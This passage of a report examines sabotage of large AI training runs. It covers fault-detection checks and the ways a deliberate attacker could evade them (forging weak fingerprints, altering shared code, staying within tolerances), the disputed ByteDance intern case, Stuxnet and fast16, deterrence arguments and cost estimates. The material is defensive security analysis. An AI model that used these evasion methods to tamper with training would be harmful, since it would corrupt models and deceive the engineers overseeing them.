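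Faults that strike while a GPU is still adding up an entry often change it by only 2% to 9% of a typical value. Napolean and colleagues' method located and repaired 55% of these faults when they set it up for errors as large as a typical entry, and all of them after they adjusted it for the smaller errors.

### Hashes across copies of the model

In data-parallel training, every copy of the model should be identical after each update. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tests this by periodically computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each copy's weights. If the hashes differ, at least one copy is wrong. The machines read each weight once and exchange only a few bytes, so occasional checks should add little overhead.

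Poolside used 6,144 GPUs to train the larger of its two models, which has about 226 billion parameters. In one run, a single faulty machine pushed the gradient norm to around a million. Earlier runs had used the same machine, but the numbers inside the model were smaller then and the symptoms much subtler.

The hashes also exposed software bugs. In one case, the code that saved checkpoints changed the number format of some optimizer settings, but only on the first copy of the model. That copy then used 64-bit values while the others used 32-bit ones, and the copies slowly diverged. A loss curve would have been very unlikely to reveal this.

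However, the hashes show only whether the copies differ. Suppose two workers compute gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 for a parameter. The correct average is 0.2. If the first worker sends 0.5 instead, the average is 0.4, both copies apply it, and their hashes match. The check catches errors in applying the average, but not errors in the average itself.

### What changes when someone causes the error

All of these checks work better because faulty chips rarely make the same mistake at the same time. An attacker may be able to remove that advantage by causing the same mistake on every machine.

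| Check | What it assumes | Tampering that it would not reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay on two halves of the cluster | At least one half is sound | The same altered code on both halves |
| Comparison with a reference run | The reference is sound | A change that is also in the reference |
| Matrix checksum | The inputs and the formula are correct | Correct arithmetic on altered data or settings |
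| Repeating a calculation on one GPU | The error won't repeat exactly | An alteration that takes effect both times |
| Hashes across copies | An error affects only some copies | A wrong average that reaches every copy |

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that SDCHunter can't detect an error if every group of machines is wrong in the same way, and that engineers then have to fall back on machines they know to be good. They consider this unlikely because hardware faults are rare and independent. That is reasonable for chips, but tampering with shared code would make every group wrong in the same way.

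Checksums test whether a GPU multiplied two matrices correctly, but not whether those were the right matrices to multiply. Every checksum would still pass if someone changed the learning rate or removed part of the data.

These checks run on the machines they test, so someone who controls a machine could make it report the expected fingerprint instead of the true one. It's safer for the next machine in the chain to compute the fingerprint from the data it receives, though it can't check calculations whose results never leave the first machine.

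The simple fingerprints in AEGIS and OpGuard also offer little protection against deliberate forgery, because they combine values with XOR, a very fast basic operation on bits. A cryptographic hash is much harder to forge but takes longer to compute, so it suits checkpoints and files better than the millions of intermediate results in a training step.

The checks would still make sabotage harder. Tampering confined to a few machines should show up in a replay or in the hashes. To avoid that, the attacker has to alter something that all the machines share, such as the code, the data or a checkpoint, which developers can protect in other ways.

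### Verifying training by recomputing it

To catch altered code that affects every machine, a developer can have an independent auditor repeat part of the training with trusted code. The auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, processes the same batches, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint bit for bit. Repeating the whole run would double the compute required, but repeating a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints may be enough.

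K2-Horizon's largest model trained for 450,000 steps, with a checkpoint about every 250, which makes 1,800 segments. If the auditor picks segments at random, and a replay always reveals tampering in the segment it covers, the chances of detection are:

| Segments with tampering | Auditor repeats 1% of the run | Auditor repeats 5% of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% | over 99.9% |
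| 1% | 17% | 60% |
| One | 1% | 5% |

The first audit would therefore catch an attack that slows learning at every step. A brief attack would probably go undetected, but it would have less time to do damage. Google already repeated a similar share of steps while training Gemini 2.5, so repeating that share is realistic.

A mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because a faulty GPU in the original cluster could also cause one. The auditor would have to repeat the segment with the original code on healthy machines. If that reproduced the original result, the mismatch would have to come from the code or its settings, and engineers could use a tool like OpGuard to find the first operation that differed.

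The auditor also needs complete checkpoints. Wan and colleagues put the optimizer state at six times the memory of the weights. K2-Horizon's weights take up 758 gigabytes, so a resumable checkpoint would take about 5.3 terabytes, and all 1,800 would take 9.6 petabytes. If the auditor chose segments during the run, the developer could keep only the 90 starting checkpoints for a 5% sample, or about 480 terabytes. The developer would need only a hash of the checkpoint at the end of each segment. The auditor should announce each choice only after the training system has recorded the hashes, or an attacker could behave well in the chosen segments.

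A smaller cluster could do the audit more slowly. With a tenth of the machines, repeating 5% of the run would take about half as long as the original training. But the smaller cluster would have to add the gradients in the same order as the large one, and standard training software often rearranges the calculation when the number of GPUs changes.

Mixed hardware is a more serious obstacle. Different GPU generations, or even different versions of the same library, can add numbers in a different order. Zhou and colleagues call exact repeatability fragile in clusters that mix them, because one upgrade can break it.

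The auditor could accept small differences instead, but this makes the comparison much weaker. With controls that make runs repeatable, OpGuard located the first faulty operation in all 20 of ByteDance's production failures. Without those controls, it located only ten exactly when differences of up to 10⁻⁵ were allowed, and seven when the limit was 10⁻³. Napolean and colleagues also found that normal rounding noise depends on the multiplication library and the number format, so no single limit suits every machine. An attacker could try to keep each change within the limit, much as the colluding workers in *A Little Is Enough* stayed within normal variation.

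For an exact comparison, the auditor should use the same GPU model and software versions as the original run. But identical machines could share the same altered firmware, and the replay would then repeat the error. A different type of chip would avoid this problem, though the comparison would no longer be exact. A developer who worries about both problems could do most audits on matching hardware and a few on different hardware.

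### Protecting what the machines share

Checks for accidental errors need some ordinary security measures before they can deal with an attacker. Apart from the replay itself, these measures require little extra computing.

Training sites that exchange gradients over a network should authenticate their messages. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. Anyone who changes the message without knowing the key will almost certainly cause a mismatch. Ordinary network checksums don't offer this protection, because whoever changes a message can also recompute its checksum. The code should also cover the sender's identity and the training step, so that nobody can pass off an old gradient as a new one. Authentication can't help if the sender is compromised, since a false gradient from that machine would carry a valid code.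 Robust aggregation and replay deal with that case.

Code and data need a signed manifest that lists the approved files with a cryptographic hash of each. Before a job starts, every machine checks its files against the list. The manifest has to include third-party libraries and settings as well as the developer's own code. Poolside's data service mixes its sources during training, so a list of text files alone wouldn't show what the model was trained on. The manifest for such a system would also have to include the proportions of the sources and the order of the data.

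Poolside already keeps much of the information an investigator would need. It can trace a token in the training data to its source document, and any checkpoint to the run and settings that produced it. These records help only if an attacker can't edit them. A signature on a file shows only that someone approved it, so a harmful change that gets through review will have a valid one. Requiring a second person to approve every change makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through.

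Checkpoints should go into storage that allows new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a fixed period. Ideally, the people and programs that run the training couldn't shorten that period. This matters particularly at restarts. At Poolside, one copy of the model reads the checkpoint and sends the weights to all the others, so an altered checkpoint would reach every copy and their hashes would match. Like a digital signature, protected storage doesn't help if the checkpoint was already bad when the run saved it.

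Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance can save a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% overhead by keeping backups on other machines in the same job. This works very well for recovering from a crash, but someone who controls the cluster could also access those backups, so they can't replace a protected archive.

The audit machines should have different administrators and passwords from the training cluster, and should install their software from the signed manifest. Otherwise, someone with one stolen account could alter both the run and the replay. The audit would expose changes made on the training machines after the code was approved. If the harmful change was in the approved code, both clusters would run it, and the auditor would have to compare the approved code with an older release.

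Finally, a developer needs logs of who changed the code, data, settings and checkpoints, stored where those people can't edit them. Engineers can use the log entry for a bad change to find the checkpoints that came before it, which are probably safe to restart from. At Poolside, AI agents design experiments, monitor runs and debug problems through the same system as the researchers. Logs at such a company should record which agent made each change and who authorized it, because investigators couldn't tell an agent's mistake from a person's decision if both used a shared account.

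## Known cases of sabotage and the argument about rival states

In the best-known case of interference with AI training, engineers at ByteDance found altered software on one machine in July 2024 and checked who had logged in to it. The lawsuit that followed is still going on, and the accused intern and his former colleagues give very different accounts of what he did.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and confirmed this in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. Futurism quotes the company as saying that he "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company said the interference hadn't affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. In an internal notice in November, it said that Tian had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy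 with how the team shared out its resources. It also sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

ByteDance rejected the most dramatic rumours as exaggerated. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, says these rumours involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of US dollars. Mo and Goh of Reuters put the rumoured losses in the millions. The Chinese phrase in 杨 (2026), *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, means ten million dollars or more, so the size of the rumoured losses depends on the translation.

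During the investigation, Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to a company insider who spoke to Yicai. He gave his own account on a podcast in October 2026, in which he admitted interfering with a colleague's programs but denied ever shifting the blame. A group of former colleagues published a long document the same day. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), compared both accounts with ByteDance's notice:

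| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | About five times in ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Stopped or froze programs, using code that GPT wrote for him | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | Altered shared software and a stored model, so that training failed in ways that looked accidental |
| Whose work | One other intern's | One research project | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
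| Why | The other intern was shutting down colleagues' jobs | Unhappiness over resources | Competition for GPUs |

A Beijing court ruled that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, and ByteDance has appealed. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg interview with Tian, adds that he forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. The text of the judgment was still not public in mid-October 2026.

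Only part of this is firmly established. Tian admits that he interfered with running jobs, and the company found that he had altered code. Stopping a job is closer to an open outage than to tampering, because it leaves the model intact. The claims of disguised tampering come from the former colleagues, and no court is known to have accepted them. Five named people vouch for the document, including two of the Goku project's joint first authors, so they were in a position to know. But both sides have an interest in how the story is told. Tian had just raised nearly $30 million for a start-up, and the colleagues urge his investors to check his record.

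### How long the cause stayed hidden

If the colleagues are right, the first interference began in March and went unexplained for more than four months. It affected LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and the project's images started to come out as noise. According to Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the project's lead spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system. The trouble stopped when he downloaded a fresh copy of a language model the project used to process text, but nobody worked out at the time what had been wrong with the old copy.

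The colleagues now allege that Tian corrupted the old copy while keeping the overall size of its numbers normal. Checks on the size of the numbers would miss this, but comparing the file's hash with that of the public original would reveal it. Z Finance describes the corruption as affecting text features that the model had already produced. In that case, the team would also have needed hashes of the files containing those features.

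The colleagues say the main target from May was Goku, a video-generation project. At first, training stopped every day or two. Later it rarely ran for more than two or three hours, and then loss spikes became so frequent that useful experiments were impossible. During the worst month or two, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the run around the clock and met twice a day to hand over their findings.

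The failure rate could have been a warning. Z Finance describes a cluster of about a hundred machines. If each machine had eight GPUs and the cluster failed as often per GPU as Meta's did during the Llama 3 run, it would have stopped about once every 63 hours. A stop every day or two is not far from that rate, especially for a new project with immature code. A stop every two or three hours is about 25 times the Llama 3 rate, which is hard to attribute to chance, though a serious bug could also explain it.

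One machine in the cluster would suddenly produce enormous values while the other 99 ran normally. When engineers isolated and tested the machine, it seemed healthy. Intermittently faulty GPUs behave the same way. The account is contested, but it is the most direct evidence from a real project that tampering on a single machine can look like a hardware fault.

The colleagues also say that Tian attended the debugging meetings and changed his code in response to what the others planned to test. Any insider would have the same advantage in a team that shares every finding with everyone. A developer who begins to suspect an insider therefore has to keep part of the investigation within a small group.

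The search ended on 30 July, when a team member found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch. 凤凰网科技 describes the discovery as accidental. According to the colleagues, the login records showed only the machine's owner and Tian, who said he had wanted to study the code. The team did not pursue the matter that day because it had no further direct evidence. The next day, another colleague found what looked like sabotage programs in Tian's personal directory, and the team began matching them to the failures of the previous months.

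The interference lasted up to two months according to ByteDance's dates, and about ten days according to Tian's. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a careful attacker could last. Files in a personal directory helped the team solve this case, and an attacker who left none might have continued for longer. On the other hand, an intern in this research group could get into a colleague's machine, and a developer may guard its most expensive run much more closely.

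### Stuxnet and fast16

States have used disguised sabotage against other technical projects. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The malware changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security researcher Ralph Langner concluded that the attackers could have destroyed far more equipment at once but preferred gradual damage, which left Iran's engineers struggling to explain the repeated failures.

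Unlike a broken centrifuge, a damaged training run can restart from a sound checkpoint. Natanz also ran many nearly identical machines under stable control programs, while training code changes often, and any change might disable hidden tampering or reveal it. The false readings at Natanz are a closer parallel to AI training, because the loss and gradient norm on an engineer's screen come from software that an attacker may also have altered.

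The malware fast16 is a closer match because it corrupted calculations rather than machinery. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that the malware interfered with simulations of high explosives in two engineering programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. It acted only when the simulated material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion device. The attackers wrote versions for up to ten builds of the software, which suggests they followed their target's updates for years.

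Even specialists who examined the fast16 malware needed time to work out what it was for. SentinelOne, which first described it, had named three programs as probable targets, according to The Hacker News. Symantec confirmed two targets, and only one of them, LS-DYNA, was among SentinelOne's three.

Symantec's analysis establishes what the attackers designed fast16 to do, but not how much it delayed any weapons programme. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and writes that it was used against Iran. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, describes Iran as the likely target.

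The comparison with AI training fails in other ways. An explosives simulation has a correct answer that an uninfected computer can reproduce, but a developer doesn't know exactly how good the model would have been without tampering. Later batches in a training run can also partly repair an earlier error, while a wrong simulation result stays wrong. Because fast16 acted only under conditions its makers chose, it resembles a backdoor more than untargeted tampering.

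No developer appears to have confirmed a new case of tampering with a training run in 2026, and this year's reports about ByteDance concern events in 2024. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such tampering is rare, because companies have little reason to publicise it and nobody outside the company would hear of an attack that engineers had recorded as a hardware fault.

### The argument that sabotage would deter rivals

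*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states that compete over AI. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the others by building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state can foresee this, so none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

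*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly serious actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The first is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next are open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, followed by physical attacks on data centres.

The argument depends first on the stakes being high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that a state with superintelligence could overpower its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give other states a strong reason to act, but a modest or temporary lead would not, and attacking a nuclear power over one would be reckless. Still, governments don't need to be certain of a danger to prepare for it, so a fairly small chance of permanent defeat might be enough to make them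 act.

Rivals must also notice the attempt in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Chips and data centres are visible, but a breakthrough may come from better algorithms, and a state that misreads the signs might attack without cause. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to such critics that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that spies can learn a lot from poorly secured AI companies. Spies do seem able to find out whether a large project exists, but it is less convincing that they could tell how close it is to success, since its own researchers may not know.

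The sabotage also has to work, and covert tampering looks weak because a developer with good checkpoints and regular audits can recover from an attack after discovering it. A rival who wanted to hold a project back for years would have to attack it repeatedly. Suppose that each attack delays the developer by two weeks and has a 20% chance of being discovered. Ten attacks would cause 20 weeks of delay, but the developer would have an 89% chance of discovering at least one. On average, the first discovery would come with the fifth attack, after about ten weeks of delay, and later attacks would probably be harder.

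Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if covert sabotage failed, a state could escalate to attacking a power station or a data centre. They also think a developer would find it slow and expensive to protect its sites against the full range of attacks. This makes the threat more powerful, but it also means the argument depends on actions that could start a war.

The threat must also be believable, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading on this point. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticise the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, to stop something that its rival hasn't yet built and may not intend to use. A government might well hesitate to do this, and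 its rival might count on that hesitation.

States would also have to know which activities would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that the proposal needs clearer limits, set early enough for rivals to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors do recommend making the ladder explicit, and they want large data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They worry most about the point when AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors. That is sensible to watch for, but automation can increase gradually, and two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a project had reached it.

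### A threat that nobody recognises

Deterrence works only if the state under threat connects sabotage with its own choices. In simple terms, it will hold back if:

(p₁ − p₀) × D > G

Here p₁ is that state's estimate of the chance that rivals will sabotage its project if it goes ahead, and p₀ is its estimate of the chance that they will do so even if it holds back. D is the damage from sabotage, and G is what the state expects to gain by going ahead.

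Suppose a state would gain 100 by going ahead and lose 400 if it were sabotaged. It will hold back only if going ahead raises the chance of sabotage by more than 25 percentage points. A state that expects a 60% chance of sabotage if it goes ahead and 10% if it doesn't will hold back. If it thinks its rivals tamper with its training runs anyway, and puts the second figure at 50%, it will go ahead. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance that the other side will be safe if it complies.

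Disguising sabotage undermines both parts of this calculation. If engineers mistake an attack for a faulty GPU, their government won't learn that going ahead is dangerous. Blaming a rival for a real hardware fault may lead the government to conclude that holding back brings no safety. Hardware faults are so common in large runs that a nervous government would have plenty of chances to make this second mistake.

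A state could try to make its general ability known while keeping its methods secret, for example by warning a rival privately or admitting to an old operation. But once the rival knows that someone has tampered with its training, it will look for the weakness and repair it, so the state may lose the method it used to make the threat believable.

Disclosure by a third party could have a similar effect. The Chinese security company Antiy, in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, interprets SentinelOne's report on fast16 as a display of power. Antiy's claim about the motives of SentinelOne, a private company, is hard to test, but news of such an operation could make other states more cautious whatever the reason for publishing it. The fast16 report came about 21 years after the malware's apparent date, much too late to influence the programme the malware was meant to disrupt.

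Disguised sabotage makes more sense as a way to cause delay than as a deterrent. A state that only wants its rival's model to arrive late, or to perform badly, gains nothing by letting the rival know why. Stuxnet seems to have had a similar purpose. After it became public, Iran went on enriching uranium and installed more centrifuges. This is limited evidence about deterrence, since Stuxnet came with no public warning about how Iran could avoid it.

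## What sabotage would cost a developer

Delay is probably the most expensive result of sabotage for a developer, and the hardest to price. Wasted computing is easier to price. On 10,000 GPUs, a week's halt wastes about $4 million of machine time, while a hardware error that sets training back 35 steps wastes about $2,300.

### Five kinds of cost

In the formulas below, n is the number of GPUs, T is the planned length of the run in hours, and c is the price of one GPU for one hour.

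| Cost | What it covers | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasted compute | Steps that teach the model less than they should | f × n × T × c, where f is the share of the run wasted |
| Repeated steps | Steps that the developer runs again after a rollback | k × t × n × c / 3,600, for k steps of t seconds each |
| Diagnosis | Idle machines and staff time | h × n × c + w, for h idle hours and w in staff pay |
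| Delay | Income or advantage lost through a later release | d × V, for d days worth V each |
| Weaker model | The lower quality of the finished model | The cost of repairing it, or the income lost by leaving it as it is, whichever is smaller |

If an attack wastes a tenth of a run, the developer can train for longer to make up the difference, which uses more compute and delays the release, or it can stop on the planned date and accept a slightly weaker model. It won't normally do both, so adding the two losses together would count the same damage twice.

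### The price of a GPU-hour

The example is a training run on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. The figure comes from the research firm's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The example uses a contract price rather than an advertised one because most rented GPUs are on contracts of six months or longer.

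At $2.35, the whole run costs $33.8 million and one day of it costs $564,000. Other prices would change every figure in proportion:

| Source of the price | Per GPU-hour | Whole run | One idle week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $24.5 million | $2.9 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $33.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $39.5 million | $4.6 million |
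| Nebius, pay-as-you-go, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $64.8 million | $7.6 million |

The third price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which doesn't name the index it uses, so that price is only a rough check. The last price is what the cloud company Nebius charges customers without a long contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for the newer B200, but a B200 does more work in that time.

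A developer that owns its GPUs doesn't pay rent, but it gives up the chance to use them for something else. The rental price is a reasonable estimate of that loss.

### Three incidents in the example run

Suppose that each training step takes ten seconds.

| Incident | GPU-hours lost | Cost of the compute | Share of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fault that loses 35 steps | 972 | $2,300 | 0.007% |
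| A 10% slowdown throughout | 1.44 million | $3.4 million | 10% |
| A week's halt | 1.68 million | $3.9 million | 11.7% |

The attacker would need nearly 1,500 faults of the first kind, or about 25 a day, to waste as much compute as the slowdown would. At the rate ByteDance found with AEGIS, its continuous checking system, ordinary hardware would cause about seven silent incidents in the whole run. If each one wasted 35 steps, they would cost about $17,000 in total.

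Rollbacks can cost much more. K2-Horizon's largest model lost 10,000 steps to rollbacks, and repeating that many on the example cluster would take 28 hours and cost $650,000.

Interruptions are expensive too. In one example in SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a cluster is interrupted every 4.8 hours and loses 12.9% of its time, or about 37 minutes per interruption. These figures come from example settings, not measurements. The calculator's inputs include the time needed to identify the failure, switch to other machines and restart the job. On 10,000 GPUs, a 37-minute stop would cost about $14,500, six times as much as the fault that loses 35 steps.

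A week's halt also takes up staff time. If 20 people each spend 60 hours on the investigation, at $300 an hour including overheads, their time costs $360,000, about a tenth of the cost of the idle GPUs. That ratio seems realistic, since Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) write in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that many companies building large models spend ten times as much on GPUs as on employees.

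Engineers' pay may understate what the developer loses when its best engineers stop their normal work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $14 million per employee a year. At that rate, 20 people account for $5.4 million of revenue a week. But this is a company-wide average, and most of that revenue would still come in if 20 engineers spent a week on something else.

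Idle machines and staff time cost $4.3 million for the week. The roughly $1.1 million that ByteDance claimed from its former intern would cover about two idle days on the example cluster.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $2.35 | Market survey |
| Steps lost per fault | 35 | Experiments on small models |
| Cost of diagnosis | 0.029% to 290% of a run | ByteDance's estimate, based on its on-call records |
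| Cost of continuous checks | About 1% of a run | Measured, partly in production |
| Time per step | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Staff time for a week's halt | 20 people for 60 hours at $300 | Assumed |
| Value of releasing a day earlier | $1 million | Assumed |

The number of steps lost per fault is the least reliable of the measured inputs. The estimate uses the midpoint of the 30 to 40 steps reported in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, which tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. In a large cluster, averaging could reduce the number of steps lost, but Altenbernd and colleagues think the number could also grow disproportionately. Even if a fault set training back ten times as many steps, it would cost only about $23,000.

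### Why a rare fault costs more to find than to repair

Engineers usually have to make a fault happen again before they can find the machine responsible. The full set of estimates by Zheng and colleagues compares the cost of retraining with the cost of diagnosis by ordinary software methods. Both are shares of the compute for a full training run, and the last column applies the diagnosis figure to the example:

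| Share of replays that show the fault | Steps before it appears | Retraining | Diagnosis | Diagnosis in the example run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% | $9,800 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.020% | 0.29% | $98,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.110% | 2.9% | $980,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.51% | 29% | $9.8 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.51% | 290% | $98 million |

Diagnosing a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many replayed steps. If a fault appears in a share p of replayed steps, engineers need 1/p steps on average to see it once. To be 95% sure that a group of machines is healthy, they need about 3/p steps without an error. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps, that means 30,000 steps, or about three and a half days of replay at ten seconds a step.

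The amount of retraining needed for repair grows more slowly because it depends mainly on how far back the last sound checkpoint is. A rarer fault takes longer to notice, so the run saves more corrupted checkpoints in the meantime. In the table, the number of corrupted checkpoints rises from at most one to at least ten, but retraining never exceeds 1.51% of the run.

That upper figure looks doubtful because retraining costs the same in the last two rows, even though the fault in the last row takes ten times as long to appear and corrupts more checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues call their estimates optimistic and report that the real overhead was much higher. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because retraining in the last row would have to cost almost 200 times their estimate to match the cost of diagnosis.

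A developer can also decide not to look for the fault. Suppose that a fault stays active for the whole run, appears with probability p at each step, and loses 35 steps each time. The damage is then 35p of the run, while diagnosis takes 0.029%/p of the run. Both are roughly 10% of the run when the fault appears about once in 350 steps. If it appears once in 10,000 steps, the damage is 0.35% of the run, or about $118,000, while diagnosis would cost $98 million. Tolerating a fault is still risky, because faulty GPUs tend to get worse and a saboteur could do more harm later.

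Automated diagnosis reduces the cost of an interruption. With SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system, training resumes within an hour, which costs at most $23,500 on the example cluster, or 0.07% of the run.

The saving is so large partly because SDCHunter can detect a fault without a change in the loss. The rates in the table refer to visible changes in the loss curve. When Zheng and colleagues recorded the values inside a model on faulty GPUs, the first wrong value appeared well before the loss changed. A fault that affects the loss once in 10,000 steps may therefore corrupt calculations much more often, and a replay of 100 steps has a fair chance of catching it. If the calculations also go wrong only once in 10,000 steps, an automated system could also need many replays.

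### What lost compute does to the model

Researchers use scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the example run could train a model with 230 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The last term of the formula is then 0.084.

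Suppose that wasting a tenth of the run has the same effect as removing a tenth of the text. The last term grows by a factor of 0.9^−0.28, or about 3%, so the loss rises by 0.0025. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula again, using data reconstructed from the original paper's graphs, and got different constants. Their version gives about half the rise:

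| Share of the run wasted | Rise in loss, original formula | Rise in loss, revised formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 25% | 0.0070 | 0.0035 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The uncertainty is larger than the gap between the columns. Both formulas are based on models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and the constants depend on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens. An attack that biases the gradients may also harm the model in a different way than missing text does.

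Still, by both formulas, a 10% slowdown, which wastes $3.4 million worth of training, has a smaller effect than the seed variation of 0.0027 in the OpenEuroLLM experiments.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much wasted training a rise in loss corresponds to. A rise of 0.003 across all subjects is equivalent to wasting 12% of the example run ($4.0 million) by the original formula, or 22% ($7.4 million) by the revised one. These figures are high because, late in training, a developer has to spend a lot of money for a very small improvement. Customers would not necessarily pay millions of dollars more for a model whose loss was 0.003 lower.

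The conversion doesn't work for capability suppression. If the same 0.003 comes entirely from chemistry, training on more text of every kind would be a wasteful way to remove it. Training on more chemistry text might repair the model with much less training, but the developer would have to know that chemistry was the problem. Until then, the cost depends on how many customers need chemistry and how soon they notice.

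If the developer discovered the damage late and had to repeat 22% of the run, as in the earlier case of damaged parameters that went unnoticed for 100,000 steps, it would pay $7.5 million and lose about 13 days.

### What a late release costs

A delay does more harm when a rival's model would soon overtake the new one, and how soon that happens varies a lot. GPT-4 led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and reported a higher score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. A week's delay would have shortened GPT-4's time in the lead by about 2%, while Gemini 3 Pro would have come out after a model that beat it at coding.

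A more general estimate uses the speed of technical progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A model released a week late therefore needs about 2% more compute to be as competitive as it would have been on time (1.1% to 3.2% across the interval). In the example, 2% is about $0.7 million.

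Rivals also spend more each year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, or 2.7% a week. If a rival's largest training runs grow at the same rate, the developer would need nearly 5% more compute, at a cost of $1.6 million, to make up for a week's delay.

These estimates leave out lost sales. Suppose the new model would add $1 million a day to gross profit while it was ahead. A week's delay would then lose $7 million, bringing the total cost of the halt, including idle machines and staff, to $11.3 million. The $1 million figure is only illustrative, and more than 60% of the total depends on it.

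The true value could be much higher for one of the largest developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the whole example run would cost less than the company spends in eight hours, and a day's delay to its main product could easily cost it more than $1 million.

The cost could also be much lower. Customers may wait, or keep paying for the older model. After pre-training, a developer has months of further training and testing to do, and some of that work can start on an earlier checkpoint while engineers repair the run. A week's halt might then delay the release by only a few days.

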